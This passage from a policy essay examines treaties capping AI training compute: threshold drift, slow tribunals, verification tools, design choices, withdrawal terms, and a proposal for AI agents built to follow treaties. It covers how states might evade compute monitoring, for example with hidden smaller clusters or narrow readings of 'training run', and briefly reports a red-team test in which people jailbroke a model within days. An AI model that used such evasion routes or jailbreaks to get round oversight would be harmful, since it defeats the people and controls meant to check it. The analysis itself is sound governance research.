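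Capability might therefore rise more slowly under a cap than the headline rates suggest. In an extreme version of this argument, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that capability would eventually level off if nobody could increase training compute. But it also notes that developers under a long-term limit might look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. No leading AI industry has yet operated under a binding cap, so the rate of drift is a guess.

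Governments may disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising it makes sense if the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, but a threshold meant to hold capability down has to fall. If a treaty doesn't state its purpose, governments that want a higher limit and those that want a lower one can both claim to be keeping it up to date.

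### Who gains from a literal reading

Suppose the leading state trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before the treaty, and a newcomer may use only 10<sup>25</sup>. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the newcomer can match the old model in about two years and one month without breaking the rule. The newcomer will probably insist on the literal number, while the leader will appeal to the treaty's purpose and ask for a lower limit.

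The leader and the newcomer may switch positions on whether generating training data counts toward the limit. The leader has a better old model for writing that data, so it benefits if the work doesn't count. The newcomer may then argue from the treaty's purpose that it should.

The choice of reading can matter a lot when the race is close. In the opening example, the wide count is almost 1.9 times the narrow one, which is about how much efficiency would improve in seven months at the threefold rate. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months too, although that lead reflects chips and data as well as efficiency.

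A tribunal could help with only part of this. It can stop a state from redefining the treaty's words. "Training" is a fairly generic word, so if the treaty had no end date, judges might follow the San Juan judgment and extend the term to methods that nobody used when the parties signed. But they could not read 10<sup>25</sup> as 10<sup>24</sup>, so the parties would have to revise the treaty to keep the number from becoming outdated.

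### Rulings in years, training in days

The Philippines waited about three and a half years for its award against China. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes less than 12 days on the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples. If a tribunal took as long to rule on the first such run, a state could finish more than 100 of them, one after another, before the ruling. At the threefold rate, efficiency would have improved about 45-fold by then.

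A late ruling does more harm here than in a fishing dispute. If Norland lost its case, it could stop discarding cod next season and the stock might recover. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that once a dangerous model exists, other states may be unable to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

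The MIRI draft's deadlines of 36 hours and five days suit the technology better. In five days the same 10,000 chips would complete 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the limit in the example, so inspectors could still intervene if somebody noticed the run when it began. The draft also gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site after the council orders a challenge inspection, and allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. A party that discovers an excessive run on its own territory must halt and report it, and needs the technical body's approval to resume.

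An inspector can pause a run based on a provisional reading of the rule, so that the disputed model isn't completed during the months judges may need to decide what "training run" means.

### What inspectors have to establish first

The opening example assumed that everyone knew the three figures. In a real case, judges would need evidence of how much computation each step took and whether all three steps contributed to the same model. They would also need some assurance that the state wasn't training another model on chips nobody knew about, since it could otherwise lose the case and keep training on those chips.

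Reinterpreting a compute limit can also hide evidence of the computation that the new reading excludes. A state that believes only initial training counts may also believe that it needs to report only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A treaty can avoid this by requiring states to report all the computation behind a model, including any they think doesn't count towards the limit. Scher and colleagues partly address this by requiring developers to show inspectors all the training code and data before any monitored run, which might reveal that an older model wrote some of the code or data.

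Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds are lowered. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months, so a state could break the limit at one of these smaller sites.

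The research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to look only for large sites, and located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips, or even millions, have no known owner.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it. The methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready.

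| What judges would want to know | Possible check | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing a customer used | Cloud providers' billing records | Available now |
| Whether chips were training a model or running one | Software that recognises types of work | Available if the operator cooperates |
| Whether a declared site matches its description | Power records and physical inspection | Available now |
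| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to servers at known places | Near-term |
| How many operations a chip performed | Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Whether a given computation produced a given model | Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development |

Software that distinguishes training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. In the example, it could help separate the data-generation step, which runs an old model, from the two training steps.

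Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the operator's software can access them. Chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Until then, judges would rely on bills, electricity records, inspectors and the state's own declarations. Even a perfect meter would measure only the three amounts, and somebody would still have to decide whether to add them together.

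### Seven design choices and what they cost

The simplest protection is a precise annex that specifies which steps to add up, in which number format and with what margin of error. Courts seldom update precise terms, and vague wording led to the WTO's dispute over zeroing. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as an example of how a number can prevent such arguments. But exact limits also make it easier for states to see where they might find a way around them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships' size and guns, and according to Finke several parties still violated it, some only in spirit and others outright. Writing the annex would also require governments to reveal a good deal about how their developers train models.

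*Scheduled reviews* of the threshold would deal with drift. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years but accept that this may be too slow. At the threefold rate, the limit would loosen 27-fold between conferences unless the technical body adjusted it sooner. The default matters as much as the date, because if the old number stays in force whenever states disagree, a government that benefits from drift only has to stall. The treaty could instead cut the limit automatically unless the parties agree otherwise, but because estimates range from three to 60, the cut could be much too small or too large. Each review would also give a state that had grown stronger another chance to demand a small concession, as Fearon's and Powell's bargaining models predict.

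A standing technical panel could tell a state before a run begins whether generating data counts under the treaty's limits. If it published its reasons, other governments could cite them, as they have cited the South China Sea award. But experts would in effect write part of the treaty, and developers would have to show them confidential plans. Panel members should stay in office until successors arrive, so that blocked appointments can't disable the panel as they did the WTO's Appellate Body, though powerful states may object to that safeguard.

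*Interim orders* would let the panel or inspectors pause a run while the dispute continues. Russia's slow response to the sea tribunal's orders suggests that an order to pause training would need people on site who could enforce it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the operator of a consolidated data centre can cut power to all its chips from one place. A country might file a complaint just to delay a rival. A mistaken order against a cluster of 10,000 H100s would idle chips that cost about $310 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give. The treaty could limit the length of a pause and make the accuser pay for complaints made in bad faith.

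The evidence from UNCLOS favours no security opt-out, since military exclusions there have helped keep the dispute over naval surveillance away from judges. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would not cover the training runs governments fear most, but without the exclusion, some major powers might refuse to join. Barnett notes that states may hold many AI chips in secret military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. A possible compromise is to verify only the total computation at such sites and keep the model's purpose secret, but that would depend on the secure meters nobody has built yet.

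*Voting without the accused* would remove the veto that weakens the MIRI council. But on a council of two, excluding the accused would let the accuser decide alone, and excluding both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would leave no one to vote. The rule would therefore work only on a larger council that includes members both Washington and Beijing trust. Such a council would probably be slower, and either government could lose a vote on its own security.

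Losing access to chips would be a much heavier penalty than a critical judgment, and it is possible because few firms supply the industry. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and just three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the earlier pricing model, the threat raises *C*, the loss from an adverse ruling, but only for a state that depends on imports. States could also stockpile chips before the treaty starts, and Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation. The sanction would thus tend to weaken as a later-capable state built its own industry. Some engineers propose chips that slow to 1 percent of their normal performance when a licence expires, but many importing countries would see that as foreign control over their infrastructure.

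Stricter terms may also reduce the number of members, and even a few absences matter. If the states outside the treaty held only 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, they would have about a million, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might manage a small number of holdouts. He classifies a refusal of international verification as reversible, but algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This favors getting states into the treaty early, even on weaker terms. But a state that joins with a veto has little reason to give it up later. Precise annexes and wide reporting duties probably deter fewer states than losing a security opt-out or a veto would, so they are the more realistic place to begin.

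### Relaxing the limit and leaving the treaty

Most proposed caps are meant to end someday. Finke distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the limit once states have met it, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies what must be achieved before the whole treaty ends. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early.

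Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxation, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. This gives up much of the hope of locking the rule in, since a state that dislikes it can wait for the term to end instead of reinterpreting it. But it also spares states from having to promise how they will behave once they are much stronger. If the limit stayed the same for all five years, threefold annual improvement would loosen it 243-fold.

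The next dispute could be over the conditions for relaxing a limit. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. States could cite the first result to argue for a higher limit, or the second to argue against one.

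Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which would apply only in extraordinary circumstances. It is meant to be short enough that, if a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began building a data centre, members would be free to respond before the centre was finished. Four months would fall at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, so it is fairly short but not unusual. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

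The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal of large chip clusters, which better guards against a member that leaves in order to race ahead. With only four months' notice and no duty to surrender chips, a departing state could build its data centre while still bound and start training the day it left. But Finke assumes that great powers comply with the treaty mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a state that felt threatened might ignore the 12-month rule and violate the treaty immediately. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or data centres in third countries, but do not include them in the draft.

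### AI agents built to follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of commitment, under which states would build their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to obey instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, an agent managing a government data centre would refuse to start a training run above the treaty's limit. If other states could verify this design, they might be able to monitor each government's instructions to its agents less intrusively.

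The agent would still need an interpretation of "training run". If its government had trained it to count only initial training, it would start the later training as instructed, and every copy of it would apply the same narrow reading. The article considers having agents use the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation. They would then have to weigh the treaty's purpose and the parties' later conduct, and competent human lawyers disagree about both.

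The article also suggests giving these treaties special rules of interpretation and their own arbitral or judicial bodies. That could make adjudication much more powerful than it is now, because a treaty could require every party's agents to adopt each new ruling immediately. But a mistaken ruling would spread just as quickly, and states would have to give the tribunal more power over their daily conduct than they have given almost any international court.

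The article also argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. If it did, the actions of thousands of agents might count as that state's practice in applying the treaty. Other parties would have to watch the agents' behaviour for narrow readings of the treaty and object to them, because silence could eventually help establish agreement to those readings.
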